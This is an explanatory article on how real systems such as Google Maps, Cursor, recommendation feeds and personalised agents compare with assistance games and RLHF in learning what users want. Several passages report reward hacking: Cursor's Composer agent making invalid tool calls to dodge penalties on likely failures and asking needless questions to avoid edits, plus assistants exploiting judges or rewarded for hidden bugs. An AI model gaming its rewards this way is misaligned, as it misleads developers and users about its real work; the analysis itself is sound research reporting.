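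Tempting content isn't always bad for the user. In another example from Kleinberg and colleagues, more tempting items are also more valuable, so engagement and benefit rise together up to a point. The platform needs evidence other than engagement to find that point. It could look at whether she comes back, because her deliberate side makes that decision, but in this model returning shows only that she doesn't expect to be worse off for it. The model also keeps her preferences fixed, so it leaves out feeds that change what people want.

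A Boltzmann model with a low β would not correct the error, because the impulsive side always errs towards watching more.

### What Google Maps learned from 110 million trips

Google Maps is a much closer match to inverse reinforcement learning. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), Barnes and colleagues learned a reward for every road segment on a map with about 200 million states. They used trips from a two-week period, with the users' identities removed, and left out trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual lengths.

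The system observes the route someone takes to a known destination, infers rewards that would make such routes likely, and recommends the route with the highest total reward. Since the user has already typed in the destination, θ only has to describe how people like to travel. Google can compute the rewards once for every segment, store them, and run an ordinary route search for each request, whereas an imitation policy would have to run again at every step of every requested route.

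The earlier method used predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, its recommendation exactly matched the driver's route on 42.8% of trips, compared with 49.6% for the new method. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the researchers tested in fewer cities, the share rose from 44.8% to 55.6%. These are relative gains of roughly 16% and 24%. The new method still failed to match the driver's exact route on about half of car trips, though a recommendation that differs by one turn counts as a miss.

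The results for driving in nine test cities show where the improvement came from:

| How the system scores a route | Exact matches |
|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% |
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% |
| Learned weights on road features | 45.5% |
| Neural network using road features | 46.3% |
| Separate learned adjustment for every road segment | 49.3% |
| Neural network plus separate adjustments | 50.3% |

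Learning general tastes, such as how much people mind a poor road surface, helped less than learning adjustments for particular roads. These adjustments can reflect scenery or a dangerous junction that the map's data leave out, but they can also reflect a mistake in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a useful road as private because of a gate that is never closed. The system learned a large bonus for the gated segment, which cancelled the error and restored the sensible route. If someone later corrected the map but left the bonus in place, the app would send too many people along that segment.

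Barnes and colleagues also compared models of human choice. The best one assumed that a driver chooses with some randomness among all the possible routes for the next ten road segments and then follows the best route from there. It beat the next-best model by only 0.4% for driving. A method that assumed drivers always take the best route did worse, with 46.8% exact matches instead of 50.3%. Allowing for imperfect choices improved the results here, but the exact form of the imperfection made little difference.

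All the trips came from people using active navigation, who usually have a suggested route on the screen. Some of their choices may therefore reflect the app's suggestions rather than their own preferences. This probably favoured the old method in the comparison, so the new one may be better than the figures suggest.

The rewards vary by region, not by person. If most people in the commuter's area don't mind hills, the app will keep recommending the hill road to her, however often she takes the river road. Barnes and colleagues suggest personalisation as future work. They also expect that some of the learned rewards don't reflect what travellers want. Outside researchers can't check this with the same data, because privacy rules prevent Google from releasing the trips.

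### Suggestions that programmers accept or reject

Code editors get a clear response to each suggestion. Cursor, an editor with built-in AI, predicts a programmer's next edit whenever she types or moves the cursor. She can press Tab to accept the suggestion. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how the company trains on these responses, which come from more than 400 million requests a day.

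In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it is worth:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only if p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

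In an assistance game, the threshold for showing a suggestion would depend on how much the individual programmer gains from a good suggestion and how much a bad one disturbs her. Cursor's developers instead set the threshold through their choice of rewards. Programmers who hate interruptions produce different data from those who barely notice them, but data from both groups trains the same model.

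The training method makes suggestions more likely if they earned a high reward. It works only with data from the current version of the model, so for each training step the company has to release a new version and collect responses to it, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate. This implies about as many accepted suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main benefit is fewer unwanted suggestions.

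Acceptance is still only a proxy, because a programmer may accept a suggestion and then delete most of it. GitHub also counts the characters that people keep. In *The road to better completions*, it reports 20% more accepted and retained characters with its new model, and a 12% higher acceptance rate.

### When the model games its users' reactions

Cursor later extended the approach to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands by itself. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes rewards based on how people respond to the agent's work. The company can release an improved version every five hours. In a test on users, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

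One advantage of this method is that developers don't have to build a simulated user, which would introduce its own errors. Unlike AssistanceZero, a popular product can be trained on its customers' responses. The developers still have to assume what those responses mean, and training Composer exposed gaps in those assumptions.

At first, the developers threw out examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a broken command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

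In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Unlike an assistant in CIRL, it had no incentive to stop asking when the answers were no longer worth the interruption. The developers noticed that it was editing less and less, and changed the reward to stabilise its behaviour.

Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with among real users than on a benchmark, because users are trying to get something done. This is true of failures that users can see, but a programmer who keeps code with a hidden security flaw gives the same signal as one who keeps good code.

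### What a mouse reveals about an answer

Only about 1 to 3% of people who use chat assistants click the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, according to earlier research cited by Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. They tested whether reading behaviour could supply the missing feedback. In their study, 59 online workers asked language models 1,336 questions about topics of their choice while software recorded the position of the mouse and used a webcam to estimate where they were looking.

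For 695 of the questions, workers saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred. A model that read only the text predicted their choices with 55% accuracy, little better than chance. Adding mouse and gaze data raised this to 64%. Accuracy was 63% with the mouse alone and 61% with gaze alone. People tended to read further into the answer they liked and spend longer on it. Mouse data was especially useful for long answers, which workers had to scroll through.

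Chang and colleagues then used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. Another language model scored the trained models' answers on a ten-point scale. Training with the text-only predictions raised the average score by 0.12 points, compared with 0.35 for the mouse-based predictions. Including gaze data reduced the gain to 0.19, probably because the webcam estimates were noisy.

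These results show that reading behaviour contains some information about preferences, but the workers knew they would have to compare the answers. Someone at home might read a confusing answer slowly because she can't follow it, or stop reading a good one because she found what she needed in the first line. The prediction model also learned what the movements meant from explicit ratings, so it reduces the need for ratings but doesn't remove it. Chang and colleagues warn that their work could encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent.

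An edit can be more informative than a glance because it shows what the user wanted instead. Chang and colleagues cite Gao and colleagues, who infer users' preferences from their edits.

### Agents that remember their users

Mouse data can improve a model for everyone, while personalised agents try to learn what one user wants and apply it in later tasks. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that store a written profile, a list of past events or learned numbers. When a new request arrives, these agents add some of the stored information to the prompt or use it in planning.

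*Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that some current commercial memory services store earlier information and select parts of it for each request, while other products keep structured user profiles. Li and colleagues also found that outsiders who interact with an agent can infer private information about its user from the agent's choices, even without seeing the stored records.

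A profile entry such as "likes spicy food" differs from a belief in the CIRL sense because it doesn't include the probability that the statement is true, or how likely the user's past meals would have been if she had preferred something else. Without those numbers, the agent has no direct way to calculate whether a question is worth asking.

A useful memory also has to affect the right decisions. *From Profiling to Synthesis* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who usually likes spicy food but has just had a wisdom tooth removed. An agent may remember the operation if asked about it, yet still order a spicy dinner. The paper's benchmark has 6,962 tasks based on the histories of 400 simulated users. Only about one exchange in a hundred is relevant to a task, and the users' preferences can change or conflict.

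GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, scored 69.2 out of 100. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 66.9 with a simple search of the history, 62.9 inside Claude Code, a general-purpose agent, and 81.9 inside an agent designed to search the history in several ways and turn what it finds into a plan. However, a language model wrote the histories, so the benchmark measures whether agents recover preferences that a program put there. Real users may be less consistent, and there is no record of what they actually want to score agents against.

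Agents also make the opposite mistake and apply preferences where they don't belong. A user who enjoys jokes in everyday chats probably doesn't want them in a letter to her landlord. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) found that models often recognise such cases but apply the preferences anyway. On one test, Google's Gemma-4-31B identified 99% of the preferences that didn't apply when it only had to label them. When it had to write the response, a judging model rated the text 9.44 out of 10 for how strongly it reflected those same preferences.

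Jang and colleagues could still read from the model's internal activity whether each preference applied. But just telling a model that it would have to write an answer made it more likely to label preferences as applicable, whether or not they were. More reasoning didn't solve the problem, but subtracting a fixed amount from the score for "apply" reduced it while losing few of the preferences that did apply.

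These experiments show that a language model can have the right information about a user but use it too little or too much, and better inference alone won't fix either mistake.

### An agent that tries alternatives

In *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, Gan, Tang and Liu (2026) track a user's habits with a small program on her device rather than with the language model. When she asks for a cappuccino, the program chooses between coffee-ordering tools according to how often each one has satisfied her. The language model only identifies the type of request and checks whether she named a particular tool, in which case her instruction overrides the habit.

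One version of the program always picks the tool with the best success rate. Another adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score of a tool = estimated success + α × uncertainty about the estimate

Suppose one tool has succeeded in 6 of 10 orders and another failed the only time the agent tried it. The first version will never try the second tool again unless the first tool's record gets much worse. If the other version adds a bonus of 1 ÷ √(number of tries) to each tool's success rate, the tools score 0.92 and 1.00, so it tries the second tool again. This is a limited form of acting to learn, and it keeps an assistant from settling on the worse café after one bad cup from the better one. In simulated tests, Gan and colleagues found that separating habits from language in this way led to fewer wrong choices than leaving both to a language model with a memory.

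### How close are these systems to an assistance game?

The table compares each system with CIRL. Google Maps is the only product here known to infer a reward function and then plan with it, but it learns from past trips and doesn't interact with the traveller to find out more. Cursor interacts constantly with its users and varies its suggestions during training, but this shows the company what programmers accept on average, not what any one programmer is trying to build. Gan and colleagues' agent comes closest to learning about one person by experiment, though its goals are only choices between a few tools.

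| System | Belief over goals? | Explicit model of the person? | Acts to learn more? | Plans over many steps? | What it pursues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRL (theory) | Yes, updated by Bayes' rule | Yes, including how she teaches | Yes, if the information is worth its cost | Yes | Her own reward |
| X's For You feed | No, only probabilities of actions | Predicts what she will do, not why | Not in the published scoring rule | No, it scores single posts | Proxy: weighted engagement |
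| Google Maps | No, one reward function per region | Yes, a model of imperfect route choice | No | Yes, to the destination | Estimate of what travellers in the region prefer |
| Cursor Tab | No | No, acceptance is learned implicitly | Only by varying suggestions in training | Slightly, through follow-on suggestions | Proxy: accepted suggestions |
| Cursor Composer | None described | None described | Asks questions, but once did so to avoid penalties | Yes, within a coding task | Proxy: users' reactions, such as keeping its edits |
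| Agents with a memory | Usually a profile or records without probabilities | Rarely | Some can ask | Yes, within a task | Her request, adjusted for remembered preferences |
| Gan and colleagues' agent (prototype) | Partly, estimates with uncertainty for each tool | A simple one: feedback shows whether the tool was right | Yes, by trying uncertain tools | No, one choice at a time | Proxy: positive feedback |

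## Why are today's AI assistants not trained as assistance games?

Developers turned language models into useful chat assistants largely through RLHF. In a 2026 talk, Lambert, who runs an online book about RLHF, explains that people developed it because many objectives are easy to judge but hard to write as an exact reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning addresses the same difficulty. RLHF handles it by asking people to judge outputs, while CIRL has the person and the assistant work on the same task.

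### Training on ratings

RLHF starts with a language model that has learned to predict text. The standard version has three steps:

1. The model learns to imitate good responses to sample requests.
2. The model writes several responses to each of many new requests, and raters choose the ones they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which scores responses.
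3. The language model practises on more requests. Reinforcement learning makes responses with high scores more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the model produced by the first step.

Developers usually assume that raters choose between two responses according to the Boltzmann formula, with β = 1 and scores in place of values. The second step is therefore a simple form of reward inference from the raters' choices. But it usually produces one reward function for everybody, and the third step treats that function as known.

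| | Standard RLHF | Assistance game |
|---|---|---|
| Where the person is | Outside the task, comparing responses | Inside the task, acting alongside the assistant |
| What training evaluates | One response at a time | Everything until the task ends |
| What the assistant maximises | Predicted approval | The operator's reward, which it can't see |

Judging one response at a time undervalues questions, because their benefit comes only later. In the commuter's choice between two routes, asking was worth 9 and guessing 7, but the value of asking depended on what the app did after she answered. A rater who compares the question with a suggested route doesn't see that benefit. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages clarifying questions for this reason.

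The difference between approval and the operator's reward matters most when people can't check the work. If raters prefer code that looks finished but has a hidden bug, RLHF teaches the model to write more code like it. In an assistance game, the model gains nothing by fooling the operator, because the reward depends on what she actually wanted. However, a developer who trains a real model still needs a way to calculate that reward.

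The rater's position outside the task matters less in itself. It causes trouble mainly when the rater has to guess what somebody else wanted.

### What newer training has changed

Developers now also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing programs that must pass tests. *Kimi K2* (2025), a report on a large Chinese language model, describes training with checkable rewards and with tool-use examples from simulated and real environments. *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that developers ran agents in 51 million small virtual machines for a successor model.

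This training narrows two of the differences. The reward can cover a long series of actions, and a program that fails its tests gets no reward, however good it looks. But the agent usually receives a complete statement of the task, and there may be no person to help, so it gets little practice at working out what someone left unsaid.

Other researchers have put a person back into training by having a language model play that role. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes a shift towards training with these simulated users and rewarding the outcome of whole conversations. One such system, UserRL, covers tasks such as travel planning and clarifying what a user means. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that UserRL helped a mid-sized open model outperform proprietary ones and that tests with people confirmed the result, though those tests had only five participants.

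### Too difficult, or not useful enough?

Looking back in 2026, Lawrence Chan, who worked on the assistive bandit, thought assistance games had not caught on because they were too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings, and because the theory was not very fruitful. By 2022, developers had settled on a cruder method, in which they trained a reward model on human preferences and then optimised a neural network against it. This method did not include a person acting alongside the AI, or allow for people being unsure of their own preferences.

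Laidlaw and colleagues also blame practical difficulties, but think developers can overcome them. The difficulties are the computation needed to plan under uncertainty about the reward and the need for a model that predicts how people respond to the assistant. RLHF needs only a much simpler model of how raters choose between responses.

Their Minecraft assistant is good evidence that both difficulties can be overcome. But the game could calculate the reward exactly by counting blocks, and there is no similar count for a helpful conversation. Researchers have continued to work on the theory despite Chan's criticism. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues published their learning algorithms in July 2026, but their guarantee requires the operator to follow an algorithm too, so it gives the developer of a chat assistant little to use directly.

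Another reason is that language models have made part of the problem easier. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced CIRL in 2016, the most impressive AI systems were game players such as AlphaGo, which knew nothing about what people want outside the game. CIRL simply assumed a prior over θ. A language model learns a lot about people's wishes from text, so it can guess that someone planning a funeral doesn't want jokes.

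A good prior reduces the advantage of an assistance game. In the commuter example, the app gained from asking only when it was less than 5/6 sure which route she wanted. If general knowledge makes a language model 90% sure, its best policy is to guess, and an assistant trained with RLHF might do that anyway.

However, general knowledge doesn't reveal everything about a particular request. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed details from descriptions of photographs and had a small language model guess them. Without asking any questions, it recovered only 14.8% of the hidden details. This test is harder than many everyday requests because photographs contain many arbitrary details, but people's requests also depend on facts that a model can't guess.

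### A conversation as an assistance game

Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the following game:

| Part of the game | In a conversation |
|---|---|
| Actions | Messages from the user and the assistant |
| State | All the messages so far |
| θ | A written description of the task, hidden from the assistant |
| Operator | A language model that knows the description and plays the user |
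| Reward | Another language model's judgement of whether the assistant completed the task |

The assistant would have a reason to ask questions because the reward comes at the end. It would also have less reason to deceive the simulated user, since the judge checks the result against the description. For coding, θ could be a set of tests, some hidden from the user. The assistant would then gain from fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed.

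The language model that judges an assistant can also be wrong. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) warn that the assistant can learn to exploit the judge's biases. They used two judges for training and three different ones for testing.

Researchers have already built much of this proposal, often without calling it an assistance game. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), the user has information about the task that the assistant lacks, and the reward is:

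reward = success at the task − cost of the user's effort

The effort depends on the number of turns and the length of the messages. In principle, penalizing this effort gives the assistant a reason to stop asking questions when another answer wouldn't help enough to justify it.

### Learning what to ask

M R and colleagues trained their model as the assistant in a game of this kind. They broke each photograph's description into separate details, hid between 1 and 15 of them, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. A simulated user knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant could ask as many questions as there were hidden details. It then wrote a description for an image generator, and its reward was the share of the hidden details that this description included.

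The model tried each request 32 times and learned from the differences between attempts. If an attempt recovered three of four details and the average was two, its reward was 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 above average, so training made the messages in that attempt more likely. After training, the model recovered 78.2% of the hidden details, up from 27.7%. Its guesses without asking questions had not improved, so the gain came from the conversation.

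The researchers then asked 76 people to describe pictures so that an image generator could recreate them. People could answer up to 15 questions and stop at any time. With the trained assistant, the final description moved about twice as far towards the reference description as with the untrained one (0.035 against 0.018 on a similarity measure). People also answered fewer questions, 2.8 per picture rather than 4.9, though both the questions and the answers were longer. This is good evidence that training with a simulated user can help real people. However, the participants could look at the picture throughout, and someone who is still deciding what she wants might find the same questions harder to answer.

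The model learned which questions to ask better than it learned when to stop. In further simulations where it could choose how many questions to ask, it stopped too early, and the share of details it recovered was 7 to 13 percentage points lower. In training, the number of questions was fixed and the reward did not penalize asking them, so the model had no practice at judging whether another question was worth asking.

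More reasoning doesn't automatically solve this problem. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini ambiguous questions at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, the model asked very few clarifying questions, and its answers did not consistently improve. It seemed to use the extra reasoning to refine its answer to its first interpretation of each question.

Asking whatever reduces uncertainty most can also lead to unnecessary questions. Asking the commuter what colour their car is might greatly reduce a navigation app's uncertainty, but the answer wouldn't change the route. In the same experiments, methods based on reducing uncertainty were about as accurate as REVOIR, which estimates how much an answer would improve the result, but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

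A final score can also hide whether an assistant was unsure of its interpretation. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) therefore records the assistant's confidence when it commits to an interpretation and separates assistants that are "honestly uncertain" from those that are "confidently wrong".

### Who plays the user?

The simulated user is the human model in this kind of training, so the assistant can learn the wrong habits from an unrealistic one. The easiest way to simulate a user is to tell a language model to play one. But *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports that models playing users cooperate too readily, which can make assistants look better than they are.

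*UserProxyBench* (2026) found that when simulated users revealed too much, agents that completed their tasks asked 0.26 fewer questions and made 1.06 fewer tool calls per task, but received the same reward. Training on those conversations would reward an agent for gathering less information, and the agent could then fail with a real user who says less.

Suh and colleagues tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. They trained copies of the same small assistant with different partners and kept everything else the same. Some partners were language models told to act like users. Others had learned from what real people wrote in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with chatbots. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original on other real conversations, where a win meant meeting more items on a checklist:

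| Partner in training | Size (billions of parameters) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Told to play a user | 14 | 55.4% |
| Same, with real opening messages | 14 | 59.9% |
| Told to play a user with a given personality | 14 | 61.3% |
| Same, using a newer and larger model | 32 | 63.3% |
| Trained on real users' messages | 7 | 67.9% |
| Trained on real users' messages | 14 | 68.4% |
| Trained on real users' messages | 32 | 75.0% |

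A larger role-playing model brought no significant improvement, but the largest model trained on real messages clearly helped. Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger role-playing model writes more fluently without behaving more like a person. The best models of human players in Minecraft had also learned from recordings of real players.

The assistant trained with the simplest role-player had adapted to an unusually easy partner. It scored 88.5 out of 100 with that partner but only 72.9 with one that had learned from real messages. The assistant trained with the more realistic partner scored 88.7 and 82.5 with the same two partners, respectively.

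In one study, 283 people held a writing conversation with two assistants at once and chose the better response at each turn. The assistant trained with the realistic partner won 58% of the time against the original. The one trained with the role-player won 51%, which is no clear improvement. The participants chose their own topics, so they knew better than an outside rater what they wanted. But they still chose one response at a time, so the study measured their approval more directly than whether they reached their goals.

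Role-playing worked well enough for M R and colleagues, probably because their simulated user only had to answer questions about a fixed description. A person writing a story with an assistant, however, may change direction or lose patience.

Making the simulated user less helpful is not enough to make it realistic. M R and colleagues also trained an assistant with users who could stop answering at any time, but it did no better with impatient users than the assistant trained with patient ones. *Not Every User Says It All* limited how much of the user's reply reached the agent during training. None of its training schedules worked better for users who said little than training with users who said a lot.

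Researchers are still improving the simulators. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) starts with a model trained on real conversations, then uses reinforcement learning to keep it closer to the user's goal. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) takes the reward from the simulated user itself. This produced better assistants than using a separate judge, with less computation. But it also removes one of the safeguards in Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal, so the assistant may earn a high reward by fooling the simulated user.

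### Helping too soon

An assistant can also understand a problem perfectly and help in a way the person doesn't want. *AI Assistants Overassist* (Teo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested when a language model acting as a teacher interrupts a student, played by another language model. The student wrote out its reasoning on 1,500 problems in mathematics, code debugging and brain teasers. The teacher saw this reasoning 50 characters at a time and could interrupt once with a message.

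The four models tested as teachers interrupted 90% of the time, on average after seeing only 18% of the reasoning. Their messages corrected 25.5% of the answers and spoiled 5.4%, so they were useful overall. But the student did no better on new problems that needed the same skills.

For 30 brain teasers, the researchers also asked 25 people to act as teachers in the same way:

| | People | Language models |
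|---|---|---|
| Interrupted the student | 74% | 94% |
| Average share of the reasoning seen first | 74% | 24% |
| Interruptions that revealed the full solution | 5.4% | 14.2% |

When the models were given the student's whole attempt and told whether the answer was correct, they interrupted far less often and almost never when the student was right. Some of the early interruptions may therefore come from a lack of information about whether the student needs help. But the models gave away much more of the solution than people did, even with this information. Since the student was simulated, the study can't show how much a real learner would lose.

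Training in an assistance game would not necessarily correct this. Suppose a student wants to solve a puzzle herself, but the judge gives 1 point for a correct answer and subtracts 0.1 for each turn. The penalty discourages useful hints as well as unnecessary questions, so an assistant that reveals the answer immediately earns 0.9, while one that gives three hints before she solves it earns 0.7.

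The task description has to say that she wants to learn, and the judge has to check whether she did. If the judge instead gave her a new puzzle, and she solved it 70% of the time after hints and 20% of the time after being told the answer, giving hints would earn 0.4 on average and telling her the answer would earn 0.1. Developers would also need a simulated student who learns as people do, which is harder than simulating one who answers questions. Teo and colleagues mention Ellis and colleagues' work on empowering users as another possible direction, though empowerment doesn't directly measure what a person has learned.

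### Using the game to design an interface

Designers can use the framework to think through these choices without using it to train a model. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface as a game in which a user and an assistant take turns working on a task. Designers have to state what each player can observe and do, what each wants, and what counts as success. The model gives shared definitions for terms such as adaptation, augmentation and delegation, which researchers in different fields use differently.

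CIRL is a special case of a more general game in which the user and assistant may have different objectives and both may lack information. Nobody can solve the general game efficiently, so designers have to add assumptions, such as that the user's policy is known.

One example from Gori and colleagues is an email program that sorts messages and suggests replies. The program isn't told whether its user cares more about urgent work or messages from friends, so it has to infer this from what she does. Their software library lets a designer test different ways of helping on simulated users before building the program. The simulation can include a user who moves a message only to teach the program where it belongs.
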